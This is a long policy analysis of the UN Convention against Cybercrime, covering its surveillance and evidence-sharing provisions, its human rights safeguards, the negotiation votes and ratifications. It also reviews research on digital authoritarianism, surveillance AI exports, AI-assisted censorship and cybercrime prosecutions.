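The Convention's surveillance powers apply to specific criminal investigations, so it does not require states to monitor everyone. But Article 23 extends these powers to electronic evidence of any crime, with no minimum sentence. If a country fines people for insulting officials, its police must be able to search a suspect's phone for evidence of the insult. The Convention itself limits only the interception of content to serious offences, which each state defines, but a state may also choose to limit the real-time collection of traffic data to certain offences.

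Russia and China long ago gave their police the powers the Convention requires, so it will change little there. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *From Budapest to Hanoi*, expect it to prompt new laws in the many developing countries that lack these powers. The effect on domestic surveillance will probably be greatest in those countries and will depend on how well their courts supervise the police.

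### Sharing evidence with other states

For the 11 listed offences, states must help each other in almost every way, including by extraditing suspects, taking witness statements, confiscating stolen money and sharing all kinds of evidence. For any other "serious crime", they only have to share electronic evidence.

Article 2 defines a serious crime as any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not it involves a computer or has a victim. This includes murder, and also blasphemy in a country that punishes it with five years in prison. The UN's 2000 treaty against organised crime uses the same four-year definition, but unlike the Convention, it generally applies only if the crime also crosses borders and involves an organised criminal group.

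The definition does not specify whose law sets the sentence, but a state that wants evidence will naturally cite its own. Governments can therefore bring an offence within the treaty by increasing the penalty. In March 2023 Russia raised the maximum sentence for the basic offence of spreading "false information" about its army from three years to five. Nothing suggests that it did so with the Convention in mind, since the text was still being negotiated, but the offence now meets the threshold. Turkey's 2022 offence of spreading disinformation does not meet it, because the basic form carries a maximum of three years.

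Police typically start by asking another country to preserve a suspect's data, which it must do for at least 60 days while they prepare a formal request for mutual legal assistance. If that country discovers that a provider in a third country also carried the suspect's messages, it must quickly disclose enough traffic data to identify the provider.

The duty to help other states is weaker for live surveillance. States need only "endeavour" to collect traffic data or intercept content for each other, within the limits of their own laws. Article 40 also allows authorities to send another state information about criminal matters without a request. This sharing is voluntary and has no four-year threshold, so police forces in friendly states could use it to exchange information about minor offences.

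If two states already have a mutual legal assistance treaty, its rules replace most of Article 40 of the Convention unless the states agree otherwise. The Convention will therefore matter most between countries without such a treaty, which often have little experience with each other's courts.

### The safeguards

Article 6 requires parties to carry out the Convention consistently with their obligations under international human rights law. It also bars interpreting the Convention as permitting the "suppression" of rights such as freedom of expression, religion and peaceful assembly.

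Article 24 requires each state to limit the police powers through safeguards in its own law, which must protect human rights and include the principle of proportionality. The safeguards must include, "as appropriate", review by a judge or another independent body and the right to an effective remedy. They also apply when police use the powers on behalf of a foreign government.

Both articles depend on obligations that differ between states. China, for example, never ratified the 1966 Covenant on civil and political rights. Article 24 also specifies that independent review is domestic, so a state whose judges approve every police application could claim to comply.

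The Convention's other main protection is the right to refuse a request. A state may refuse to share evidence if:

- the act is not a crime under its own law (dual criminality)
- helping would be likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests
- its own law would forbid its police to take the same step in a similar case at home
- its data protection law does not allow the transfer
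- it has substantial grounds to believe that the other state wants to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, sex, race, language, nationality or ethnic origin.

The last of these, Article 40(22), goes further than the UN's 2000 treaty on organised crime, which has a similar clause only for extradition. The UN's treaties on terrorist bombings and terrorist financing already applied such a clause to requests for evidence.

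A state that refuses a request for help must give reasons. Before refusing on the grounds of its essential interests, it must discuss with the requesting state whether it could help under certain conditions. The state that receives evidence may use it only for the case described in the request, unless the sender agrees to another use or the evidence helps the defence.

### The votes of August 2024

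Negotiators planned to finish in February 2024 but could not settle several key issues and met again on 29 July, according to GI-TOC's *Cyber convention check-in* (2024). Human rights remained among the most disputed subjects. *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*, from CADE, a project that supports civil-society groups, reports that Iraq wanted to delete the second paragraph of Article 6, Egypt wanted to remove the list of rights, and India proposed replacing "suppression" with "restriction". India's change would probably have strengthened the paragraph, because governments restrict speech far more often than they admit to suppressing it, although human rights law allows some restrictions.

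Iran, Russia and Cuba argued that a crime treaty should not contain so many references to human rights. New Zealand, Canada, Switzerland and others replied that leaving them out would hinder cooperation. They had a point, because a court in a democracy is more likely to block the transfer of evidence if the treaty gives it no assurances about human rights.

Costa Rica wanted to let states refuse requests concerning political offences. France, Canada and the United States supported this, but Russia, Nigeria and Pakistan called it subjective and open to misuse. The treaty does not include this ground for refusal. The protection in Article 40(22) is harder to use because it depends on the requesting government's motive. Officials can often recognise a political offence, such as belonging to a banned party, from the charge alone, but they need evidence to prove why prosecutors pursued someone.

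On the final day of decisions, the committee's chair proposed approving the text by consensus. Iran objected to several provisions, so the chair declared that delegates had exhausted all efforts at consensus and held votes, according to the United Nations' *Draft report* (2024). Iran wanted to delete the exceptions for sexual images, the second paragraph of Article 6, Article 40(22) and wording in Article 24.

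Iran's motion to delete the paragraph in Article 6 failed by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Adopts Controversial Cybercrime Treaty* reports that Russia, India, Sudan, Venezuela, Syria, North Korea and Libya were among the states that supported Iran. India's vote does not fit a simple split between democracies and autocracies, though Freedom House rates India only "partly free". The committee also defeated Iran's other motions.

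In its *Explanation of Position* (2024), Iran argued that the UN's treaties on corruption and organised crime have no human rights provisions, yet nearly every country has signed or joined them. It said that adding such provisions would politicise police cooperation. The Convention does have more safeguards than these older treaties. Russia complained that the text was "oversaturated with human rights safeguards", according to Inquirer's *UN approves its 1st treaty targeting cybercrime*.

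Iran also announced that it would interpret the Convention in line with its own laws and its religious and cultural values. The votes kept the safeguards in the text, but the states that lost those votes could still interpret the safeguards in their own way.

### Compared with the Budapest Convention

The UN convention's police powers closely follow those in the Budapest Convention. The two treaties differ mainly in which crimes their evidence-sharing rules cover, what safeguards they include, and who can join.

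| | UN Convention | Budapest Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing electronic evidence | The 11 offences and any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any crime |
| General article on human rights | Yes | No |
| Limits on police powers | Safeguards in national law, in line with each state's human rights obligations | Similar, but the text names the European Convention on Human Rights and the 1966 Covenant |
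| Political cases | State may refuse if the request aims to punish political opinions | State may refuse if it considers the offence political |
| Direct access to data abroad | None | Police may obtain some data without asking the other government |
| Membership | Open to every state | Non-members of the Council of Europe usually need an invitation, which requires the parties' unanimous consent |

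The Council of Europe's side-by-side comparison, *Provisions of the draft UN treaty*, shows that the Budapest Convention has no counterpart to the UN convention's Article 6. Budapest also has no four-year threshold for sharing evidence. On paper, its duty to share is therefore broader than the UN's, and a party can, for example, ask for electronic evidence of a minor theft.

Parties to the Budapest Convention can keep a government out, and most of those in Europe also answer to the European Court of Human Rights, where a journalist can challenge the use of her emails. The convention had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), but not all of them are democracies. Turkey and Azerbaijan have belonged for more than a decade, and both have jailed journalists. Rwanda joined in 2025.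 The problem of sharing evidence with repressive governments therefore predates the UN treaty, which will bring in more of them.

### One request: a journalist's emails

A journalist who has moved abroad might write about corruption in her home country's army. Prosecutors at home might then charge her with spreading "false information", punishable by up to five years in prison, and seek her emails, probably to find out which officers talked to her.

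The Convention doesn't help them extradite her, because its extradition article covers only the 11 listed offences and false information is not one of them. But the charge meets the four-year threshold, so they can ask for electronic evidence. Her sources are still in the country and may be in more danger than she is.

#### When the recipient is a democracy

Suppose she lives in a democracy with no such offence and her email provider is based there. Her home country's police first ask the democracy to preserve her emails. It usually cannot refuse at this stage on the ground that her articles are legal there, because Article 42 excludes dual criminality, the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries, as a condition for preserving data. A state can reserve the right to refuse if it expects that requirement not to be met when the data is due to be disclosed, and a democracy worried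 about such requests should make this reservation when it ratifies. Even without the reservation, it can refuse if preservation would harm its essential interests, if its own police could not do the same in a similar case, or if the request aims to punish her for her opinions. Otherwise it must have the provider keep the emails for at least 60 days. The requesting police can ask that she not be told.

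The country that receives the formal request may refuse it because her articles are not a crime there, or because it concludes that the prosecutors are punishing her for her opinions. The Convention would also let it send the emails. However, Article 6 requires it to respect its human rights obligations, so a country bound by the 1966 Covenant or the European Convention on Human Rights would have strong legal reasons to refuse, and perhaps a duty to.

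The prosecutors might do better to accuse her of tax fraud or money laundering. Either charge would satisfy dual criminality, and the recipient would have to find other grounds for refusal. Its officials would be working from a file the prosecutors wrote. Interpol faced the same difficulty with Russia's charges against Bill Browder. Dual criminality also protects her less in a democracy that, like Kenya, has its own law against false information.

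#### When the recipient is an autocracy

Now suppose she has settled in an authoritarian state that also punishes false information. The dual criminality test is met, so that state must give her home country the "widest measure" of help unless it invokes one of the grounds for refusal. It might do so if it is quarrelling with her home country, but probably not out of concern for her. If it had no such crime, it could still choose to help.

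Article 6 and the limits on police powers apply here too, but the recipient's own officials and courts decide whether it has complied. The journalist may never find out about the request, because the requesting state can demand confidentiality. The country hosting her may also intercept her future emails, if its law allows it.

Friendly autocracies can already do much of this. Uzbekistan sent Huseyincan Celil to China without the Convention. The treaty would add a legal basis for cooperation between countries that have no agreement with each other, along with contact points and a standard procedure. A minister could also claim that handing over a journalist's emails fulfils a UN obligation. The journalist's lawyers could cite Article 6 in response, but they would need a court willing to consider the argument.

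#### When the provider is American

The United States has not signed the Convention, so if an American company held the emails, the prosecutors could not use the treaty to request them from the US government. They would have to use older channels, and an American court would be unlikely to order disclosure over lawful criticism of an army. But Article 27 requires states to be able to order people on their territory to hand over data those people control. If the company has staff in an authoritarian country, the police there might pressure them to retrieve emails stored in the United States.

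### Critics and defenders

Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and large technology companies opposed the treaty. So did analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank hawkish on Russia and China, who saw it as a way for those governments to promote state control of the internet. Its defenders include the British government, most EU governments and the Council of Europe's cybercrime experts. In July 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) recommended that the EU itself join, although the European Data Protection Board, an independent EU body, had at first urged caution.

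**Does the treaty help governments to prosecute speech?** Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch called the treaty "an unprecedented surveillance tool without adequate safeguards" and predicted that governments would use it against journalists and activists, WorldECR (2024) reported. Defenders can answer that its powers come from the Budapest Convention, which has operated for two decades and has no four-year threshold. That is a good answer to "unprecedented", but it doesn't address the UN treaty's wider membership. Brown's concern is strongest when two authoritarian states share evidence and much weaker when the data are held in a country such as Germany.

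The Council of Europe's experts concluded that the convention contains the "minimum safeguards necessary for international cooperation", Propp and Kennedy-Mayo report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation said the text was still "riddled with unresolved human rights issues" and urged states to vote against it. Britain promised not to cooperate with any country that fails to comply with the safeguards, though British officials acknowledged that several states had already tried to "deny or dodge" them, according to The Record. Britain can withhold evidence held in Britain, but it cannot stop two other parties from ignoring the safeguards when they cooperate with each other.

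**Will it endanger security researchers?** Researchers often break into systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Microsoft told the negotiators that the wording on unauthorised access would "weaken global cyber security", TechCentral.ie reported. The International Chamber of Commerce's statement *Global business urges governments to reject new international cybercrime treaty* (2024) made a similar complaint. States can avoid the problem by punishing access only when the intruder has a dishonest purpose, as Azerbaijan has chosen to do, but this is optional, as is the article recognising researchers' work. Companies also fear that governments will use Article 28 to make engineers reveal security secrets. This risk is not new, because the Budapest Convention has a nearly identical clause, but it may grow as more authoritarian states join the UN convention.

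US officials told reporters that the convention would lead more countries to respond to American arrest warrants in cybercrime cases. It should help most where police now lack both investigative powers and a legal basis for requesting evidence from abroad. But much of the data that foreign police want is in the United States. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo quote an organisation that works on transnational crime, which predicts that without American participation the treaty's operational value "will be close to zero". That seems too pessimistic, since other countries also hold evidence that is useful to their neighbours. The harm is also limited while the United States stays out, because a censor can't use the treaty to get emails from there.

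Critics and defenders disagree partly about what would happen without the treaty. By the final votes, Russia had a majority for some kind of UN treaty, so rejecting this text no longer meant relying on the Budapest Convention alone. Democracies that join also gain votes on how the treaty develops. But each democracy that signs makes the treaty more respectable, and authoritarian governments can point to that signature when they defend their own use of the treaty.

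### Who has joined

The Convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025 and had 72 signatories by the end of the ceremony, according to GI-TOC. They included Russia, China, Iran, North Korea, Britain, France and the EU. Germany signed in June 2026, Canada in July, and the Netherlands, Norway and India in September, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories at the start of December, including two-thirds of the EU's members. States can sign until 31 December 2026 and accede after that. The United States had not ruled out signing after the Hanoi ceremony, but it has not signed.

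Only three signatories have ratified the Convention: Qatar in February 2026, and Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April. It will take effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. GI-TOC predicted after the ceremony that reaching 40 would not take long, but more than a year later the treaty is still 37 short. Parliaments are often slow, so the low count is weak evidence of how many governments will eventually join. Meduza reports that Russia planned to send the treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026 and to ratify it with reservations.

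Freedom House rates all three of the first parties "not free". All three have also opted out of Article 63, which would let another party take a dispute over the treaty to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice. The Soviet bloc also rejected outside judges when it joined the 1936 broadcasting treaty. If Vietnam helped to prosecute a blogger and a democracy that had joined the treaty thought this broke Article 6, the democracy could complain but could not force Vietnam to go to court. Opting out is common in UN treaties, and some democracies do it, so it is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

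Qatar went further and declared that the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images do not bind it, saying that they contradict Islamic law, national legislation and Qatari values. It may object to the exceptions for consent and private images, since it bans pornography altogether. But its reservation covers the articles in full, including the offences against children. Vietnam declared that it would apply the Convention in line with its constitution and laws, and on the basis of reciprocity.

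### Who may watch

Once the Convention is in force, its parties will meet in a regular conference to review how it works. Article 57 leaves the conference to decide how observers take part. The committee that wrote the treaty met in January 2026 to draft these rules and failed to agree on Rules 16 and 17, which cover campaign groups, companies and academics, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

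A proposal from Mexico became the basis for further talks. Governments still disagree about how long an organisation's accreditation should last, when observers may speak, and whether they may refer to the situation in a particular country. Anjum and Abdalla report that the talks have since continued informally and that outside groups have been able to see little of them. The original negotiations were much more open, and accredited groups circulated papers, lobbied delegates and addressed the meetings.

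The rule on naming countries matters most for someone like the journalist. The Convention gives her no international body to complain to, and a government that helped prosecute her is unlikely to report itself. A human rights group might be the only participant willing to raise her case. If the conference barred the group from naming countries, the group could discuss the misuse of evidence in general but could not identify the government that asked for her emails or the one that sent them.

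## What research on digital authoritarianism shows about surveillance technology and cybercrime laws

Chinese security agencies buy more facial-recognition technology after local unrest, and the purchases seem to make later unrest less likely. Many kinds of governments, including elected ones, use cybercrime and "false news" laws against their critics. It is much harder to show that international agreements cause these practices, because many of these governments had adopted them before signing any agreement.

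### Where the term came from

The term *digital authoritarianism* became common after Freedom House put it in the title of its 2018 survey of internet freedom. Freedom House reported that officials from 36 of the 65 countries surveyed had attended Chinese training sessions or seminars on managing online media. In 2019 Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole, writing for the Brookings Institution, used the term only for authoritarian regimes, whether they target people at home or abroad. They described a Chinese model built on filtering and mass surveillance, and a cheaper Russian one that relies on laws, pressure on companies and disinformation.

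Their definition leaves out elected governments, whatever they do. In 2022 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identified at least 65 people connected with the Catalan independence movement as targets of spyware, software that secretly copies what is on a phone. Spain's intelligence chief reportedly told a parliamentary committee that her agency had spied on 18 of them with a judge's approval. Some later writers therefore apply the term "digital authoritarianism" to any government that uses the technology to repress people.

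Critics also object to portraying China as the exporter of surveillance technology and everyone else as its customer. Chinese firms compete with firms from democracies, and Feldstein notes in *Understanding the Incentives Driving Digital Repression* that spyware companies based in Europe, Israel and the United States sell far more than Chinese ones. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, accepts that China subsidises and sells surveillance technology, but argues that local politics explain demand better than any Chinese plan to remake other countries. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, makes a similar argument about Africa in *Don't Blame China for the Rise of Digital Authoritarianism in Africa* (2021).

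Uganda has dealt with surveillance suppliers from both autocracies and democracies. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei helped Ugandan officials read the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. Huawei denied this. Ugandan police have also bought phone-cracking equipment from the Israeli company Cellebrite.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

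The most careful evidence on whether AI helps a government control its population comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They then searched almost three million government procurement contracts for purchases of facial-recognition AI by police and other security agencies, and matched the two records by prefecture, the level of government between province and county.

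The agencies bought more AI in the quarter after unrest. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) preceded an increase in AI purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer police officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

The link could be misleading if, for example, fast-growing cities had both more protests and richer police forces. The researchers therefore used the weather, because a thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when protests are breaking out elsewhere in the country but has little to do with a police department's budget. When they counted only the unrest predicted from the weather, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

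It is harder to tell whether the technology works, because agencies buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might show more protests in places with more AI. The researchers therefore tested whether weather that usually goes with unrest had less effect where the police already owned more of the technology. One standard deviation more AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and AI combined with cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools, which suggests that the reduction came from police use rather than from having a modern local government.

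Some of these results are weak. Two of the four estimates for AI alone were statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. The GDELT figures include demands and threats as well as street protests. Prefectures that bought more AI may also have taken other steps to deter protest that the data miss, such as recruiting informants. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. In November 2022, after their data end, protests against Covid restrictions broke out in Beijing, Shanghai and other heavily monitored cities.

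The study also found that repression had helped the industry. Companies that won a security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting.

### Which governments import it

The same economists traced the exports in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They combined the sources Feldstein had gathered for a 2019 index of AI surveillance with company announcements and press reports, and identified 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China had 250 of them and the United States 215. Their main analysis covered the 100 largest economies and classified a country as a mature democracy if it scored at least 7 on the Polity scale, an older index of political systems that runs from −10 to 10.

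| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

On average, mature democracies signed about twice as many deals as the other countries, which supports the critics who say that research should not ignore democratic buyers. But mature democracies are also richer and buy more of most things. To account for this, the researchers compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as lasers and robots, and adjusted for the size of each economy. After these adjustments, weak democracies and autocracies were slightly more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI. China's exports were skewed towards weak democracies and autocracies by about 22 percentage points, while American exports were not skewed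 either way.

Weak democracies and autocracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, but not more of China's other advanced products. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. The purchases also coincided with less fair elections. Beraja and colleagues suggest that China may be exporting its surveillance state, but their data fit the War on the Rocks argument just as well: governments that fear unrest seek out surveillance technology, and China sells it. A government that is dismantling its elections would probably also buy surveillance AI, so the technology may not have caused the decline.

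The data have gaps that affect the comparison between suppliers. They rely mostly on company announcements, and an American company may prefer not to advertise a sale to a dictator, although the results hold when the researchers leave out the United States. The data cover facial recognition and related systems but not spyware, a market where Feldstein found that firms from democracies dominate. "Unrest" here also includes events as mild as a public expression of disapproval.

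### Whether digital tools keep governments in power

Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright compared dictatorships around the world in *The Digital Dictators* (2020), using the V-Dem Institute's expert ratings. Dictatorships that used more digital repression faced fewer protests. Of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and on average the survivors had used more digital repression than those that fell. This correlation doesn't establish that digital repression kept them in power, because a rich, well-organised regime is likely both to last and to afford good technology.

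In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu found a clearer causal pattern inside China by comparing counties that introduced digital surveillance systems at different times. After a county got its system, the local government spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can't identify its opponents has to keep everyone reasonably content, while one that can has less reason to spend money on the rest of the population.

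Surveillance technology depends on police who can use the information it collects. A scholar of digital repression told the United States Institute of Peace that the tools can transform control in countries such as China and Russia but achieve less in Bangladesh or Uganda, where security forces are less disciplined and have fewer trained analysts. Iran used a much cruder method in 2026. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest edition of Freedom House's annual survey, reports that the authorities cut most of the population off from the internet for about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked in February. They had already imposed a 20-day shutdown in January, during mass protests.

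### Language models as censors

Facial recognition identifies people, while language models can analyze the meaning of what they write. Because people use puns and screenshots to evade older filters that search for banned words, Chinese platforms also employ large numbers of human moderators.

In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a database of 133,000 examples that someone in China had prepared for an AI model to sort and left unprotected online. The instructions gave top priority to sensitive political, social and military subjects. The examples included a complaint about police extorting money from business owners. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of "high-risk" Uyghurs.

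Leaks and company reports like these show what some officials want, but not how well the systems work or how much content they remove that older methods would have missed. Research on these questions has barely begun.

Regulation can also push platforms towards automated censorship without mentioning it. Since February 2026, Indian rules on AI-generated content have required prominent labels and given social media platforms 3 hours, down from 36, to remove content that the authorities flag. A large platform would probably have to rely heavily on software to meet that deadline. Vesteinsson reports that civil society groups expect platforms to remove legitimate journalism and satire to be safe.

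### Cybercrime laws in court

In at least 57 of the 72 countries in Freedom House's 2025 survey, a record, people were arrested or imprisoned for what they expressed online, according to Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*. The 2026 edition covers only 38 countries because Freedom House paused work on the other 34, so its totals aren't directly comparable with those of earlier years. Conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries and improved in 8.

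These counts do not show how many people governments prosecute, or for what. A country with one arrest counts the same as one with thousands. The counts also include the United States, where Tennessee police jailed a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

#### Jordan

Jordan's parliament passed a new cybercrime law on 2 August 2023, less than three weeks after receiving the bill. Article 15 punishes people who send or share "fake news" that targets national security and community peace, or who defame someone. The penalty is at least three months in prison, a fine of 5,000 to 20,000 dinars (about $7,000 to $28,000), or both. The 2015 law set the fine at 100 to 2,000 dinars. If the target is a public body, prosecutors can now act without a complaint. Article 17 punishes provoking "strife", threatening "societal peace" and insulting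 religions with one to three years in prison. This account comes from Amnesty International's *Jordan* (2024).

Jordan's National Center for Human Rights, a state body, counted 3,170 prosecutions under Articles 15 to 17 in 2024, or about one for every 3,600 residents, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Jordan* (2026). The CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks restrictions on civil society, cites the centre's count of 2,928 between September 2023 and September 2024. The periods overlap, so the two figures cannot be added.

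The great majority of the 2024 cases concerned online defamation. Many of those may have been private disputes, so the total may overstate the number of critics in court. Amnesty estimated that the authorities charged hundreds of people in the law's first year for posts that supported the Palestinians, criticised Jordan's peace treaty with Israel, or called for peaceful protests and strikes. It investigated 15 prosecutions closely and found that in 11 of them the authorities arrested people without a summons or notice of the charges. Amnesty chose cases that involved criticism of the authorities, so the 15 can show how such prosecutions work but not how common they are.

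Ayman Sandouka, the secretary of a dissolved political party, received the longest sentence. In October 2023 he wrote a Facebook post addressed to the king about relations with Israel. In January 2025 the State Security Court sentenced him to five years for "incitement to oppose the political regime" under both the penal code and the cybercrime law. Jordan's highest ordinary court upheld the ruling that December. Human Rights Watch's *Jordan* (2026) reported in June 2026 that his lawyer's request for another review was still pending.

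If Jordan joined the UN Convention, it could ask other parties for electronic evidence about someone like Sandouka, because the treaty counts an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years as a "serious crime" and his can bring five. Article 17 of the Jordanian law falls below that threshold, with a maximum of three years. The treaty may therefore cover the gravest political cases but not most of the law's daily use.

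Jordan also illustrates the argument about suppliers. In January 2026, Citizen Lab reported that Jordanian security authorities had used Cellebrite tools on activists' phones (Arab NGO Network for Development, *Jordan*, 2026).

#### San Luis Potosí

Mexico holds competitive elections, and one of its states, San Luis Potosí, has already created an offence close to what some governments want in an international protocol. The state changed its penal code to ban using AI to generate a person's image or voice without authorisation, and intentionally spreading disinformation made with AI. The law has an exception for journalism.

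In May 2026 the authorities used the law to arrest and detain two online journalists, apparently for covering a video containing a local gang's corruption allegations against the governor. The governor said the video was AI-generated. Vesteinsson cites the case as an example of officials abusing a narrowly written law.

The narrow definition of the San Luis Potosí offence was supposed to prevent this. It names a technology, requires intent and explicitly protects reporters. But whether it applied depended on the origin of the video, and the accused governor had already made a public claim about that. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that fakes give to people caught on real recordings. An AI offence can increase this advantage, because the official can ask for an arrest as well as deny that the recording is real. Requiring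 prosecutors to produce independent forensic evidence before detaining anyone would make this harder.

Elsewhere, governments reach the same result through terrorism laws of the kind that spread after Security Council resolution 1373. In Algeria, a court sentenced Ali Mammeri, a trade union leader, to 15 years in prison for social media posts and private messages, and an appeal court cut the sentence to 10, according to MENA Rights Group (2026).

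### Do treaties change what governments do?

No global cybercrime treaty has a long record to study, but researchers have spent two decades studying whether human rights treaties reduce repression. Their early findings were discouraging.

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries' records on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation over nearly 40 years. Countries that ratified a treaty rarely behaved better than she would otherwise have expected, and sometimes behaved worse. She suggested that because monitoring is weak, a government gets credit for ratifying regardless of what it does afterwards, and that this credit can relieve pressure for real change.

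Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a similar result for 153 states between 1976 and 1999 in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005). But they also found that practices improved where people had more ties to international campaign groups, which could hold governments to the treaties they had ratified. In *Justice Lost!* (2007), they found that the treaties did not improve practices under the most repressive governments, even many years after ratification.

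In a 2008 article on why dictatorships join the UN Convention against Torture, James Vreeland found that those with several legal parties were more likely to ratify it than those with one party or none, and also more likely to torture. He argued that there are few people to torture where nobody dares to oppose the ruler, but that where opposition parties exist, the ruler tortures some opponents and signs treaties as a small concession to others. On this account, the political situation causes both the signature and the repression, and the treaty need not make the repression worse.

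More recent work is more favourable to treaties. Beth Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that they help most in countries between democracy and autocracy, where courts have some independence and people have a reason and a chance to use them. Christopher Fariss pointed out in 2014 that monitors had become stricter over time. A report from the 2000s may describe as torture something a report from the 1970s would have left out, so governments can look worse after ratification even if they have improved. When he corrected for this, ratifying the Convention against Torture was associated with better treatment of prisoners.

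These findings apply to the safeguards in the UN cybercrime convention, which depend on national law and courts. Article 6 may help journalists in countries where judges sometimes rule against the government, particularly if campaign groups can follow their cases, but it will probably do little for journalists in the most repressive states.

The early research applies much less well to the Convention's police powers. Unlike a treaty against torture, which requires governments to give up something they may want to do, a cybercrime treaty requires them to acquire powers that most police forces want anyway, so no government needs outside pressure to comply. The early research explains why a promise to respect rights may go unkept, but not what happens when one treaty combines that promise with practical help for the police.

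### Authoritarian international law

In *Authoritarian International Law?* (2020), Tom Ginsburg, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, noted that democracies have historically used treaties and international courts more than autocracies have. He argued that as autocracies grow in number and wealth, they will develop international law that helps them stay in power. He expected this law to stress sovereignty and non-interference, avoid independent courts, and support cooperation against opponents who have gone abroad. One of his main examples was the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, with its shared offences of separatism and extremism.

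Maria Debre's *Clubs of Autocrats* (2022) tests part of this idea with data on regional organisations from 1946 to 2010. It finds that autocratic governments were more likely to survive if they belonged to organisations whose other members were more autocratic. Membership protected rulers against popular unrest but not against military coups, which makes sense if neighbours fear that protests will spread to them. The study covers regional organisations in general and cannot separate the effect of police cooperation from that of loans, troops or diplomatic support.

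The UN cybercrime convention fits Ginsburg's description only in part. Its first three parties have all rejected compulsory arbitration, and its evidence rules cover crimes that each government defines for itself. But it has more human rights provisions than older UN crime treaties, it does not make extremism an offence, and most of its text comes from a treaty that European democracies wrote. Sukumar and Basu point out that most international rules on how states behave online are voluntary, and that Russia and China had tried for years to get binding ones. They think even the failed proposals matter because they show the system the two governments want, in which data cross borders only through governments, with few procedural checks. By that standard, Russia and China got a binding treaty without much of the content they wanted.

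### How cybercrime laws spread

About 80% of countries have a cybercrime law, according to the UN's trade and development body. Governments have had several models to copy, including treaties.

Jordan's government said that its 2023 cybercrime law would bring the country into line with the Arab Convention on Combating Information Technology Offences, a 2010 Arab League treaty that Jordan had ratified in 2012. *The Cybercrimes Law* (2025), a legal study of the Jordanian law, notes that the treaty does not contain several of the law's offences, including spreading false news, undermining national unity and "character assassination". The Jordanian penal code already punished them. This suggests that the government used the treaty partly to justify a law it wanted for its own reasons.

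The Arab treaty did offer some justification, though. It lists "spreading religious fanaticism and dissension" among its terrorism offences, and it obliges its parties to increase the punishment for traditional crimes committed using information technology. A minister could cite the second clause to defend heavier fines for online defamation, even though the treaty never mentions defamation. Clauses of this kind deserve close attention in any new agreement because they raise the penalties for whatever a country already treats as a crime, whether or not it should be one.

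Governments also copy laws from each other without a treaty, often from democracies. In 2017 Germany passed a law that required large platforms to remove illegal content quickly, often within 24 hours, or risk heavy fines. Jacob Mchangama and Joelle Fiss of Justitia, a Danish think tank, counted 13 countries that had adopted or proposed similar rules by 2019. Freedom House rated five of them "not free", including Russia, Belarus and Vietnam, and another five "partly free". Some of these governments cited the German law as an example. They usually copied its deadlines and fines without the independent courts and fairly precise speech offences that made the law tolerable in Germany.

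Research on human trafficking suggests that neighbours also matter for practical reasons. Beth Simmons, Paulette Lloyd and Brandon Stewart found in 2018 that countries were more likely to outlaw trafficking when countries linked to them by road had done so. A state whose neighbours crack down may worry that the traffickers will move in. States could have the same worry about fraud gangs, but it is a poor explanation for laws against insulting ministers, since lenient laws do not attract foreign satirists.

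For speech offences, domestic politics seems to be the stronger influence. CIVICUS Lens' *UN Cybercrime Convention* (2023) observes that many of the repressive states that co-sponsored the 2019 resolution for a UN treaty already had cybercrime laws that they used against dissent. Those laws came before the treaty, so it could not have prompted them.

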